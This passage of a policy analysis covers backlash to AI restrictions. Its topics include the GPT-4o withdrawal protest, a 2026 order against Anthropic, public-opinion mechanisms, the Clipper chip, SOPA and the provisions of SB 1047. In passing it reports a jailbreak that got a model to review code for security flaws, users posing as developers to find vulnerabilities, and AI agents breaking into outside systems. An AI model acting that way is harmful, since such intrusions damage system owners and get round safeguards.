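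The bill would have prohibited importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China. Its penalties came from export-control law, under which a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill did not mention DeepSeek or downloading. A court would have had to decide whether downloading a file counted as importing it, but nothing in the wording clearly excluded it. The popular reading was therefore more alarming than any likely prosecution, but it was closer to the text than Y Combinator's claim about jail had been.

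Few people were exposed. Even in June 2026, only about 3% of American adults in a Verasight survey said they had used DeepSeek in the past month. The reaction spread mainly through headlines and reposts, and no organization like a16z coordinated it. The bill did not become law, but most bills don't, so the outcry may have made no difference.

### The protest over GPT-4o

The best-documented online protest followed OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period, although software developers who paid for direct access kept the old models. Users protested in a Reddit question-and-answer session with OpenAI staff and on X under the hashtag #keep4o.

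The posts Lai studied come from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Others objected to having the decision made for them. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai tested whether such complaints were linked to claims about rights or fair process. These claims appeared in 15% of the 1,410 posts with little or no language about losing a choice, and in 52% of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed". The second figure represents only 16 posts, and someone who writes "forced" is probably already thinking about rights, so the link may partly reflect word choice. Complaints about lost choice showed no such link with expressions of grief.

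Wu's larger collection contains 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, dated August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model (up to two reasons counted per post), 37% cited trust or a relationship with it, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Wu collected only posts with the protest's own hashtag, so the figures describe committed protesters and don't measure how many users were pleased with GPT-5 or indifferent.

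The protesters were right that OpenAI had given no notice of the withdrawal. Their claim that newer models had lost their empathy is more doubtful. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this claim with a clinical assessment and did not find that a loss of empathy was the difference between the older and newer models.

### Forums and developers in June 2026

The day after the government's order to Anthropic, a thread about it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, had more than 2,600 points and 400 top-level comments. Willison (2026), a well-known developer, introduced the news on his blog with "Well this is nuts". Opinion was more divided on X, where the administration's supporters were also posting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved his department was right to throw Anthropic out.

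The most organized response was an open letter from security experts on June 14, led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Two days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150 signers. According to SC Media, a security trade publication, the signers argued that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, and that the jailbreak had only enabled a review of code for security problems, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi could also do.

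The order was unpublished, so outsiders could not check these claims against it. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of AI export controls, describes a license requirement that covered only foreigners, so posts about a ban on everyone described the order's effect, not its terms. The best support for the experts' view of the jailbreak comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and said she had seen Amazon's findings. But Axios reported that Anthropic had brought in a prominent bug hunter, apparently Moussouris, to help assess those findings, so her account is not fully independent.

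Many people also suspected that the order was revenge. Elizabeth Nolan Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* in the libertarian magazine Reason, thought it looked like payback for Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. She asked why a model too dangerous for allied countries was safe for every American. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 as well, and Mowshowitz acknowledged that this weakens the theory. Officials could still have been quicker to act against a company they disliked.

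Some of the critics wanted restrictions. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), from a group that runs public tests of AI safeguards at the DEF CON hacking conference, accepted that countries have a right to regulate their technologies. The group had helped draft the open letter because it objected to the process and to any standard that required perfect resistance to jailbreaks, which no developer can achieve. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, written before the June order, Mowshowitz had called formal approval of the biggest models good and eventually necessary, if the procedures were hard to abuse. Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047 who had helped write a poll on it, opposes most AI regulation but makes an exception for catastrophic risks. He too objected to leaving releases to the White House's discretion.

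On LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI causing a catastrophe, some commenters saw the order as a power grab, and one warned the others not to celebrate. Another commenter thought the underlying security problem was real and hard to solve, because a user can pose as a program's developer, ask for bug fixes and learn where the flaws are.

Supporters of regulation were then blamed for a policy they opposed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order "truly outrageous" but said that Anthropic had spent years inviting such controls. Others on X told Mowshowitz that he had got what he asked for, and one critic pointed out that three weeks earlier he had urged people to be happy with the president's executive order. He accepted that as a fair point. He answered the wider charge by saying that opponents of regulation had blocked the laws that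 would have set orderly procedures, which left officials to improvise when they became alarmed. Both sides were arguing about what would have happened otherwise, and neither had evidence that could settle it.

### The main arguments and the best replies

Members of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers, often suspect that large firms use safety rules to keep rivals out. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) found critics there who regarded "safety" as a front for this. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives the suspicion some support. It found signs that open models compete with closed ones in one marketplace, where the use of closed models varied with their relative price and abilities. The usual reply is to exempt small developers, as SB 1047 did with its $100 million threshold. An exemption addresses the concern well for rules on testing,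 but poorly for a ban on publishing powerful models, which would remove a source of competition whatever the threshold. It doesn't help at all when officials choose which companies get access, as they did with Mythos in June.

Developers cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Some r/LocalLLaMA users say that enforcement "becomes pointless" at that stage, and a few think companies publish partly to make legislation harder. Supporters of limits answer that models should be checked before publication because mistakes can't be undone afterward. Limiting who receives the weights doesn't guarantee that they stay private. In March 2023, a model that its developer had shared only with approved applicants leaked to the public.

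Later enforcement would also achieve more than the forum suggests. Mowshowitz thinks the government could cut off most use of a banned open model, because most people rely on hosted services, but could not stop a determined person from running it at home. That would limit a product's commercial reach but would not stop a terrorist or a hostile state. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models may undermine the safety that the restrictions are meant to protect. *Market Beliefs* cites a poll in which experts split over banning future open models that could help create weapons of mass destruction.

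A third objection is that American restrictions will push users to Chinese models. Andrew Curran, a commentator on X, put Chinese models about nine months behind and predicted that slow American releases would let them start closing the gap immediately. He expected Washington to restrict or ban Chinese models, probably within nine months, to stop them from catching up. Mowshowitz replied that approval delays the release of a model but not work on the next one. By his figures, a two-month delay would cut a nine-month lead to seven months but would not keep shrinking it. His argument assumes that delays stay short, that Chinese developers don't speed up, and that customers who are shut out altogether, as foreigners were in June, are willing to wait. He conceded that much longer delays would be dangerous. A commenter on his post noted that Europe and Taiwan would have new reasons to look elsewhere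 if only Americans could use the best models.

The fourth argument comes from the Center for American Progress, which worries that whoever approves a model can demand changes to what it will say. A LessWrong commenter expected officials to ask informally for models that favored the administration. No such request is known, but the government has already punished an AI company over its policies. After Anthropic kept its limits on military use, the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. According to Brown, a federal judge temporarily blocked the label, finding no legitimate basis for it.

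Supporters of approval answer that a law with published criteria, limited to dangerous abilities, would leave less room for such pressure than the present arrangement. Even without a licensing law, officials can apply pressure through export controls and, as the procurement-law specialist Jessica Tillipman pointed out, the government's power as a customer. Brown thinks it naive to expect Congress to write neutral rules. She may be right that no rule would prevent all abuse, but her objection applies even more to decisions made in secret.

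### What the campaigns changed

Users had their clearest success against a company, OpenAI. On August 8, 2025, a day after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the model would return for subscribers. By August 12 it was back for all paying users, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

A larger protest six months later failed. Wu found that posting peaked around February 13, 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o after 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had made later models warmer and more customizable in response to the earlier complaints. The 0.1% figure probably understates demand, because free users had not regained access to GPT-4o. Still, OpenAI seems to have given more weight to what customers used than to how much they posted.

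Objections to SB 1047 led its sponsor to change the text. Wiener wrote in July 2024 that he had made several amendments to protect startups, including the $100 million threshold, and had reworded the shutdown rule to make clear that it did not cover models outside the developer's possession. The open-source argument also gained more influential advocates in the House Democrats, who wrote to Wiener, the Assembly's speaker and Governor Gavin Newsom. They added that the tests and standards the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped". The legislature passed the bill anyway and Newsom vetoed it. By then he had heard directly from members of Congress, companies and investors, so nobody can say how much the online campaign contributed to the veto.

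The June 2026 letter asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. Lutnick's department did so 16 days later, but only after Anthropic made commitments in negotiations, and *Sovereign by necessity* notes that Fable 5 came back with tighter guardrails. The company's concessions explain the timing at least as well as the letter does. Taking a public position could also draw political attacks. Axios reported that the administration was calling the bug hunter who had assessed Amazon's findings a "radical Democrat", which gave Republicans a partisan reason to dismiss a technical judgment.

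## Four ways one restriction can change the chances of the next

The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted nineteen days, but it could still affect AI laws that Congress considers years later. Political scientists and psychologists have described four ways one policy can change the prospects of the next. In three of them, a restriction widely seen as excessive can make later laws harder to pass, because voters feel they have had enough regulation, voters come to doubt the danger it was meant to prevent, or its opponents stay organized and fight the next bill. In the fourth, it can make later laws easier to pass, because a moderate bill may look more acceptable beside an extreme one.

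### Thermostatic response

A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops once the room warms up. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that voters respond to government in much the same way:

wish for more policy = preferred level − current level

If the preferred level stays the same, any increase in policy reduces the wish for more by the same amount.

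Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strictness of AI law runs from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a total ban). The typical voter prefers 50 and current law stands at 20, so that voter wants 30 points more. A testing law raises the level to 35, and the voter now wants only 15 points more. Then an emergency order shuts down a popular model, which raises the level to 80, and the voter wants 30 points less. When the government withdraws the order, the level returns to 35 and the voter again wants 15 points more. If an accident had also raised the voter's preferred level to 70, the voter would have wanted only 10 points less under the order.

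In this model, public demand for more regulation falls even after a law that voters like, so when polls show such a drop, that does not prove that voters thought the law went too far. The model also implies that a withdrawn order has no lasting effect on this demand.

Wlezien tested the idea on federal spending, where the level of policy can be measured in dollars. From 1973 to 1991, annual surveys asked Americans whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defense, big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. He subtracted the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little" and called the result net support. He then compared yearly changes in net support with changes in the money Congress approved, adjusted for inflation, from 1977 to 1991. The surveys did not measure how much spending people wanted, so he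 used dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in for defense and expectations about the economy as a stand-in for social programs.

When Congress raised defense funding by 1%, net support for more defense spending fell by 2.7 points, other things being equal. A 1% rise in the combined funding of the five social programs lowered net support for spending on them by only 0.18 points. Wlezien attributes the difference to people hearing much less about social budgets. People responded to the total for social programs, but not to the funding of any single program except welfare.

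AI law probably resembles social spending more than defense, since most people could not name an AI law. More people would notice a shutdown of ChatGPT.

The defense estimate uses only 15 yearly observations, though it changed little (to 2.46 points) when Wlezien left out the two years with the largest increases. His equation also has a constant of 11.5 points, the amount net support would rise in a year if neither funding nor feelings about the Soviet Union changed. Dividing 11.5 by 2.7 gives about 4.3, so Congress had to raise defense funding by about 4.3% a year just to keep the demand for more from growing. If the preferred level of AI regulation also rises as models improve, an unchanged law would satisfy fewer voters each year, and any cooling effect it had would fade.

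Wlezien found that people reacted to what Congress decided, with no separate response to the budgets that agencies requested or the money they eventually spent. By analogy, the demand for AI regulation should fall when a bill is signed into law, even before it takes effect, but not when it is only introduced.

Voters need a way to learn what the government has done. Wlezien and Stuart Soroka later found that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of which way national policy is moving. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), the two also found that the whole public responds, including people who know little about politics.

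The thermostatic model does not fit every issue. Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, divide issues into partisan ones, nonpartisan ones and those that follow a long cultural shift, and find the thermostatic pattern in the partisan group. Republicans and Democrats still support AI safety tests at similar rates, so the pattern may be weak for now. It should strengthen if party cues turn AI regulation into an ordinary left-right dispute.

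### The TikTok ban as a test

TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, offers a rare chance to follow public opinion on an access restriction before and after it became law. In April 2024 President Biden signed a law that required ByteDance to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Large majorities of both parties had voted for it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. TikTok shut down in the United States for less than a day, and President Trump then postponed enforcement.

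Pew Research Center asked US adults several times whether they would support a government ban on TikTok. eMarketer's *Support for US TikTok ban wanes* gives the 2023 and 2024 figures, and Pew's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025) gives the latest.

| When Pew asked | Support for a ban | Federal policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | App barred only from government devices |
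| October 2023 | 38% | The same |
| Summer 2024 | 32% | Sell-or-ban law signed, not yet in effect |
| February–March 2025 | 34% | Law in effect, enforcement postponed |

The largest fall in support for a ban, 12 points, came before Congress had restricted the app for the public. Politicians were talking about a ban in 2023, but in Wlezien's data a request alone did not change opinion. Support fell another 6 points during the period when the law passed, which fits the thermostat, although it had been falling faster before then. It hardly changed after the brief shutdown. The thermostat therefore accounts for at most a third of the 18-point fall between March 2023 and summer 2024.

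Pew's question is not ideal for this purpose because it measures what Wlezien calls the preferred level of policy. A person who wants TikTok banned can go on wanting it banned after the law passes. The thermostat concerns whether people think the government should do more or less than it is doing now.

Losing a favorite app doesn't explain the fall either. Pew Research Center's *Support for a U.S. TikTok ban continues to decline* (2024) reported that support for a ban had also dropped sharply among people who were not on TikTok, and that half of adults doubted a ban would happen. In 2025, 45% of non-users and 12% of users supported one. Party leadership doesn't explain the first drop, because Republican leaders campaigned hard for a ban during 2023. Press Herald reported that support among Republicans still fell from 60% to 50% between the first two surveys, while the share who were unsure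 rose from 21% to 30%. Republican support was down to 39% by early 2025. By then Donald Trump, who had tried to ban the app during his first term, had come out against a ban, which may have contributed to the later part of the decline.

The first survey may have been taken when support for a TikTok ban was at a peak. A Chinese spy balloon had crossed the United States a few weeks earlier, and Congress was about to question TikTok's chief executive. Some supporters had probably not thought about what a ban involved. Opposition rose from 22% in 2023 to 32% in 2025, and 74% of those opponents cited the threat to free speech as a major reason. The increase looks more like a considered objection to a ban than a feeling that the government had already done enough.

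The TikTok case also shows that law is only loosely connected to public opinion. Congress passed the restriction after public support for it had fallen well below half, and kept it while opposition grew. A mechanism that works only by changing poll answers may therefore have little effect on the next bill, particularly on a subject that few voters consider a priority.

### Solution aversion

People may also respond to an unwelcome restriction by doubting the danger it is supposed to address, which psychologists call solution aversion. Accepting that a problem is real creates pressure to accept the proposed remedy, so a person who dislikes the remedy, perhaps because it conflicts with a belief in free markets, finds reasons to think the problem is exaggerated.

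*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies, covering climate change, air pollution and crime, that tested whether people doubt a problem when they dislike the proposed solution. In the climate experiment, according to the Niskanen Center, people heard one of two similar speeches about how the United States could help stop climate change. One proposed leading the world in green technology and profiting from it, and the other proposed leading the world in restrictive emissions policies. Both groups were given the same climate forecast. According to IFLScience, 55% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the remedy was new technology sold on the free market, but only 22% did when it was taxes or government regulation.

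Republicans who expected climate policy to hurt the economy also tended to be more skeptical of climate science. The effect isn't limited to conservatives. In the study on crime, Campbell and Kay found that supporters of gun control became skeptical about a problem when the proposed solution conflicted with their views on guns.

The 33-point gap is large, but people gave their answers soon after a single speech. Some of the gap may also reflect reasonable suspicion, not just wishful thinking. A listener who thinks politicians use climate change as an excuse for regulation has a reason to trust a forecast more when the speaker proposes something else, because the proposed remedy is evidence of the speaker's motives. Several critics of the June order likewise suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon.

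If Campbell and Kay are right, the first remedy people hear about matters a great deal for AI law. Someone who learns about the risk of AI-assisted hacking from news of a secret shutdown may conclude that officials invented the risk. The same person might believe in the risk if the proposed answer were a prize for better defenses or a rule making companies pay for damage. After the shutdown, sponsors of a later bill would have to defend both their new remedy and the claim that the danger is real.

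The TikTok surveys fit the expected pattern. In May 2023, 59% of Americans considered the app a threat to national security, including 29% who called it a major threat. By early 2025, those shares had fallen to 49% and 21%. Among people who opposed a ban, 61% told Pew that a major reason was a lack of evidence that TikTok is a threat. That share was 67% among opponents who used the app, and so had more to lose, and 51% among those who did not.

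But these figures can't show that dislike of the ban caused doubt about the threat. People may have stopped worrying first, perhaps because nothing bad happened, and then seen less reason for a ban. Users may also doubt the threat because they know the app. Republican opinion fits either order, since support for a ban and belief in the threat both fell sharply. Republicans' belief in the threat fell from 70% to 54%, while Democrats' fell only from 53% to 46%.

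In 2025, at least 15% of adults saw TikTok as a threat but did not support banning it, since 49% called it a threat and 34% supported a ban. Supporters of AI law could offer this group a milder remedy without having to convince it of the danger.

### Opponents who stay

A proposed restriction can also make later ones harder to pass without changing what most people think. It alarms people who had no reason to organize before, and they form groups, collect mailing lists, find donors and learn how to lobby. These groups remain after the government withdraws the proposal. The next proposal then faces opponents who already know the arguments and one another, and legislators who remember how much trouble the last one caused. This can happen even if the restriction never becomes law, as long as the threat is visible.

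#### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, a microchip that would scramble phone calls so that eavesdroppers could not understand them. But the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies, so that police with legal authority could listen in. Use was voluntary, though the government planned to buy enough chips to make Clipper the standard.

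*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) gives a detailed account of the fight that followed, from the viewpoint of supporters of strong encryption. When the government's standards agency asked for comments, only 2 of the 320 it received were positive. Companies such as Apple and IBM worried about their foreign customers, privacy advocates worried about surveillance, and others suspected that the government would later ban every other kind of encryption. In a 1994 press release, *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House*, the computer professionals' group CPSR announced that more than 47,000 people had signed a petition against the chip, which was circulated entirely over the internet.

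The press release also stated that 80% of the American public opposed the chip. In *80% of even the NONnet public oppose Clipper*, an email to a colleague at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, McCandlish (1994) quotes Time's report that 80% of the 1,000 Americans polled opposed the chip "when informed" about it. CPSR left out that condition, and the result must have depended on what the pollster told people. In the same poll, two-thirds thought protecting the privacy of calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps, which suggests that the opposition was real even if the 80% is too high.

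In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could keep the Clipper chip's encryption while blocking the government's access, which defeated the chip's purpose. According to EFF, the proposal was dead by 1996.

Clipper's opponents stayed organized after the chip failed. On the day the petition reached the White House, CPSR and a partner had announced a new organization, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). According to *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, a page from an MIT course, EPIC obtained government documents in 1995 showing that the FBI had concluded two years earlier that Clipper could succeed only if the government outlawed the alternatives. Officials had assured the public throughout 1994 that they had no such plan, so the discovery gave later opponents a reason not to trust official promises. It probably would not have happened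 if the campaigners had disbanded when the chip failed.

They also carried arguments from one fight to the next. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes the cryptographer Philip Zimmermann, who warned the Senate in 1996 that democracies occasionally elect "bad people", and that a surveillance system could help them stay in power. Critics of secret AI approvals have made much the same point about a future administration.

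Similar proposals followed anyway. Within about two years of Clipper's launch, the administration was promoting a version in which a certified third party would hold the keys. It offered companies looser export limits if they agreed, but industry and privacy groups resisted that too. In September 1999 the administration gave up and lifted nearly all restrictions on exporting encryption products to ordinary customers. In 2014, after Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default, the FBI's director, James Comey, asked Congress to require some means of access, reviving many of the old arguments.

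One related law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, passed during the fight. It required telephone companies to build their networks so that police could carry out lawful wiretaps. Under pressure from privacy advocates, its sponsors accepted that companies would not have to decode what their customers had encrypted themselves. Opponents failed to stop the law but removed the obligation they cared about most, an effect that a count of bills passed would miss.

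Kehl and colleagues credit the coalition with the victory, and it clearly mattered. But Clipper also had a technical flaw, and foreign companies were selling strong encryption by the mid-1990s, so the government might have lost even to a weaker opposition.

#### SOPA and PIPA

In September 2010 Senators Patrick Leahy and Orrin Hatch introduced a bill to help the Justice Department shut down websites that offered pirated films and music. Two later bills took up the idea. The House version was the Stop Online Piracy Act, or SOPA, and the Senate version was the PROTECT IP Act, or PIPA. They had support in both parties and from Hollywood, the recording industry and the US Chamber of Commerce. Leahy had been one of the most outspoken critics of the Clipper chip, so a politician who opposes one restriction may support another.

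On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia blacked out its site for a day in protest, and several million people phoned or emailed Congress. According to a ProPublica count reproduced in Thoeny (2012), the number of members of Congress supporting the bills fell from 80 to 63 by the next day, while the number opposing them rose from 31 to 122. The Daily Dot reported that 18 senators had dropped their support for PIPA, including seven former cosponsors. Congress shelved both bills.

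*Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) traces how this came about, using 9,757 online stories about the bills from September 2010 to January 2012, a map of the links between them, human coding and informal interviews. Small technology news sites, individuals and established advocacy groups did most of the early work, and larger media then spread it. Groups had been preparing for more than a year, although the protest looked sudden. Some of them had a much longer history, and Kehl and colleagues argue that campaigners used methods developed against Clipper, such as uniting companies with public-interest groups and stressing technical flaws.

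Benkler and colleagues warn that the episode may not be typical. The subject was technology, which fascinates people with the skills to run an online campaign, and the protesters only had to block one bill in a system that offers many chances to do so. Frontier AI law has both features, so the lesson may apply to it.

Lawmakers then preferred to avoid site blocking for more than a decade, according to Van der Sar's *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*. The R Street Institute says the "overwhelming backlash" caused such legislation to go dormant. This is the best evidence that a fight over one restriction can delay the next, but it doesn't show how much of the delay came from fear of another blackout. Legal streaming services were also growing in those years, which may have made piracy seem less urgent.

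Site-blocking legislation returned in 2025, when Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who had helped lead the opposition to SOPA, introduced the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act. In her office's *Rep. Lofgren Introduces Targeted Legislation to Combat Foreign Online Piracy*, she said she had spent more than a year negotiating the bill with the technology, film and television industries. It would let courts order internet providers to block large foreign piracy sites, but only after checking that the order would not cut off lawful material. Providers could choose their own blocking method and would be safe from lawsuits if they complied in good faith.

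In September 2026 two more such bills appeared within ten days. Representative Darrell Issa's bill would allow blocking orders against virtual private networks, while the competing DEFEND IP Act excludes them. Van der Sar explains in *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers* that the DEFEND IP Act merges Lofgren's earlier bill with a draft by the Republican senator Thom Tillis and has sponsors from both parties in both chambers.

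Site-blocking bills still face organized opposition. Trendacosta (2026), in *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill's Name*, attacked the DEFEND IP Act for EFF eight days after the bill was introduced. Butler (2026), in *Site Blocking Would Break More Than Piracy*, attacked Lofgren's earlier bill on behalf of a coalition of library groups, startups and civil-liberties organizations, calling it potentially "the end of the internet as we know it". But the opposition is weaker than it was in 2012. In 2025 EFF complained that "institutional memory fades and appetite for opposition wanes". None of the new bills had passed when Van der Sar compared them, so it is not yet clear whether the remaining opponents can still stop one.

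#### What this would mean for AI

The encryption restriction returned within a couple of years, and site blocking returned after thirteen. Lasting opposition seems to determine how long a proposal is delayed and which obligations it returns with, more than whether it returns. If an AI approval law followed the same path as site blocking, it would return with court review and published criteria, but only after thirteen years, which is a very long time in a field where the best models change every few months.

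Much depends on what the newly organized people want. Clipper's opponents wanted the government to have no access at all, and they never accepted a compromise on that point. Many of the executives and security experts who protested in June 2026 wanted clear rules, so some of them might support a bill that provided them. Others were already seasoned opponents. Kevin Bankston, who criticized the June restrictions, is one of the three authors of *Doomed to Repeat History?*

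### Contrast

An extreme proposal may instead help moderate reformers. People judge how reasonable something is partly by comparing it with the alternatives they have in mind. After hearing about a group that throws stones, they may find a group that holds marches more sensible, feel closer to it, and support it more. Scholars of protest call this the positive radical flank effect. The negative radical flank effect is the opposite prediction, that extremists make people think worse of the whole movement.

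Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested these predictions in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In each, participants read about an activist group, whose aims and tactics the researchers randomly varied, and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone.

In the first experiment, on animal rights, the group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating and using animals. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood over delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence. In the second, on climate change, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It either protested peacefully or damaged company property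 and threw bottles at employees' cars.

Only radical tactics reliably raised support for the moderate group. In the climate experiment, support averaged 73.2 points out of 100 after people read about a violent group and 69.3 after they read about a peaceful one. In the animal-rights experiment, the averages were 5.25 and 5.01 on a shorter scale. Each gap is about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the answers were), which is a small effect by the usual conventions. Extreme aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, and in the climate experiment they affected nothing else the researchers measured about that group.

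Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders learn more from a group's actions than from its mission statement, which groups write to make a good impression. The radical groups lost support. In the animal-rights experiment, support for the radical group fell from 3.94 to 2.99 when its tactics turned violent, about four times as much as the moderate group gained. However, the violent tactics didn't reduce support for the broader cause.

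The researchers acknowledge that their design favored this result, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. If weeks had passed in between, they might have extended their dislike of the other group to the moderate one. Opponents can also encourage this by persuading people that the two groups are the same, as some did in June 2026 when they blamed long-time supporters of AI regulation for the order.

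Other experiments have been less favorable. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results after 485 people read an invented news article about a campaign over a British university's catering and 455 read one about American protests against fracking. In six experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, a team that included Willer and Feinberg found that extreme protests lowered people's identification with the cause. The findings are compatible if people turn away from a movement when they see it as a whole but move toward a moderate group when they can tell it apart from the radical one.

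One real campaign gave a result like Simpson's. In November 2022 the group Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway for a week. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after found that those who had become more aware of the group identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organization, and supported it more. The blockade might not have caused this change, because people already warming to environmental causes might have followed the news more closely.

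Site blocking may be a slower example. *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, lists the faults of earlier efforts, such as a lack of due process and overly broad powers, and then describes what the DEFEND IP Act does instead. SOPA has become the extreme that makes its successor look careful. Even the R Street Institute, which opposes site blocking, credits the 2025 bills with being "far narrower". If the contrast helped, though, it did so only after the memory of SOPA had kept site blocking out of Congress for a decade.

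Polls in which voters strongly preferred AI safety standards to a ban on more powerful models show only that people like the middle option when someone offers it, not that the ban made standards more appealing. To find such a contrast effect, a pollster would have to ask everyone the same question about standards and mention a ban to only half of them. Higher support for standards in that half would mean that mentioning the ban had increased it. Comparing polls that set standards against a ban with polls that set them against no regulation would not show this, because the two kinds of poll asked people to make different choices.

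A bill to ban frontier models is an aim rather than a tactic, and the experiments suggest that proposing one would do little to help a testing bill. The June order might help more, because a sudden, secret shutdown is closer to a tactic. The analogy is loose, since the participants were judging violent protesters and not a government, and the Commerce Department and the sponsors of a testing bill do not belong to one movement. But many critics of the order did go on to recommend a public statute as the reasonable alternative, which is consistent with a contrast effect.

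### Telling the mechanisms apart

A single poll on whether people support AI regulation could not separate these explanations, because more than one may be at work at once and their effects can cancel out. But they produce different evidence, and they imply different outcomes after the government withdraws the restriction.

| Mechanism | What an overreach should change | Does withdrawing it undo the effect? |
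|---|---|---|
| Thermostatic response | Fewer people say there is too little regulation, but belief in the danger stays the same | Yes |
| Solution aversion | Fewer people believe in the danger, chiefly among those who dislike the remedy | Probably only if they hear of a different remedy |
| Lasting opposition | The same groups and donors fight a later, milder bill, even if polls have not moved | No |
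| Contrast | Support for a specific milder bill rises among people who have the overreach in mind | Probably, as people forget it |

The most decisive single test would be a poll that reminded a random half of respondents of the June shutdown, then asked everyone whether Congress should pass a testing law with published criteria and court review, whether advanced AI is dangerous, and whether the government is doing too little. Higher support for the law in the reminded half would favor contrast, and lower belief in the danger would favor solution aversion. If belief held steady and fewer people in that half answered "too little", the thermostat would be the better explanation, though a reminder of a withdrawn order is a weak test of it. Repeating Annenberg's early 2026 question during the nineteen days and again afterward would have been a better test.

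To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, the experiment would need about 15.7/*d*² people in each half of the sample. If the effect were as small as the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found, that means about 800 people in each half, or 1,600 in all. An ordinary poll of 1,000 would quite likely miss an effect that small.

Surveys cannot detect lasting opposition, because a small organized group can defeat a bill that most people like. Evidence of it would have to come from lobbying records, campaign spending and witness lists, compared across successive bills. Counting the AI bills passed after June 2026 would not settle the matter either, because AI agents broke into outside systems that summer, which may have increased how much regulation people wanted at the same time as the order affected their opinion of it. The shutdown affected everyone in the United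 States, so there is no comparison group like the French and Austrian programmers in the studies of Italy.

The TikTok case is also inconclusive, for similar reasons. The early fall in support counts against the thermostat, and the growing doubt about the threat is consistent with solution aversion but doesn't prove it. Lasting opposition did not prevent the law, but the dispute is recent and may still affect the next app ban. The law let ByteDance sell the app, a milder outcome that might have looked better beside an outright ban, but Pew asked only about the ban, so its data can't show whether this contrast mattered.

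## State bills in California, New York and Colorado

Two American legislatures have voted to forbid companies from releasing AI models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, California's in 2024 and New York's in 2025. California's governor vetoed the bill, and New York's governor signed that state's bill only after lawmakers agreed to remove the ban. Both states now have disclosure laws instead. Colorado passed a strict law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, then replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect.

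### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. Its strictest clause forbade developers to release such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially help cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The clause also applied to a developer's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance.

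The bill didn't require a license. Developers would have judged the risk themselves and recorded their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If the attorney general disagreed with a developer's judgment, the dispute would have gone to court. The bill didn't define "unreasonable", but it listed factors for a court to consider. One was whether the developer's safety plan was worse than those for comparable models, so a developer at least as careful as its rivals would have had a good defense.

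Before training began, the developer would have had to be able to shut the model down completely. It would also have had to write a safety plan, publish a redacted version and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

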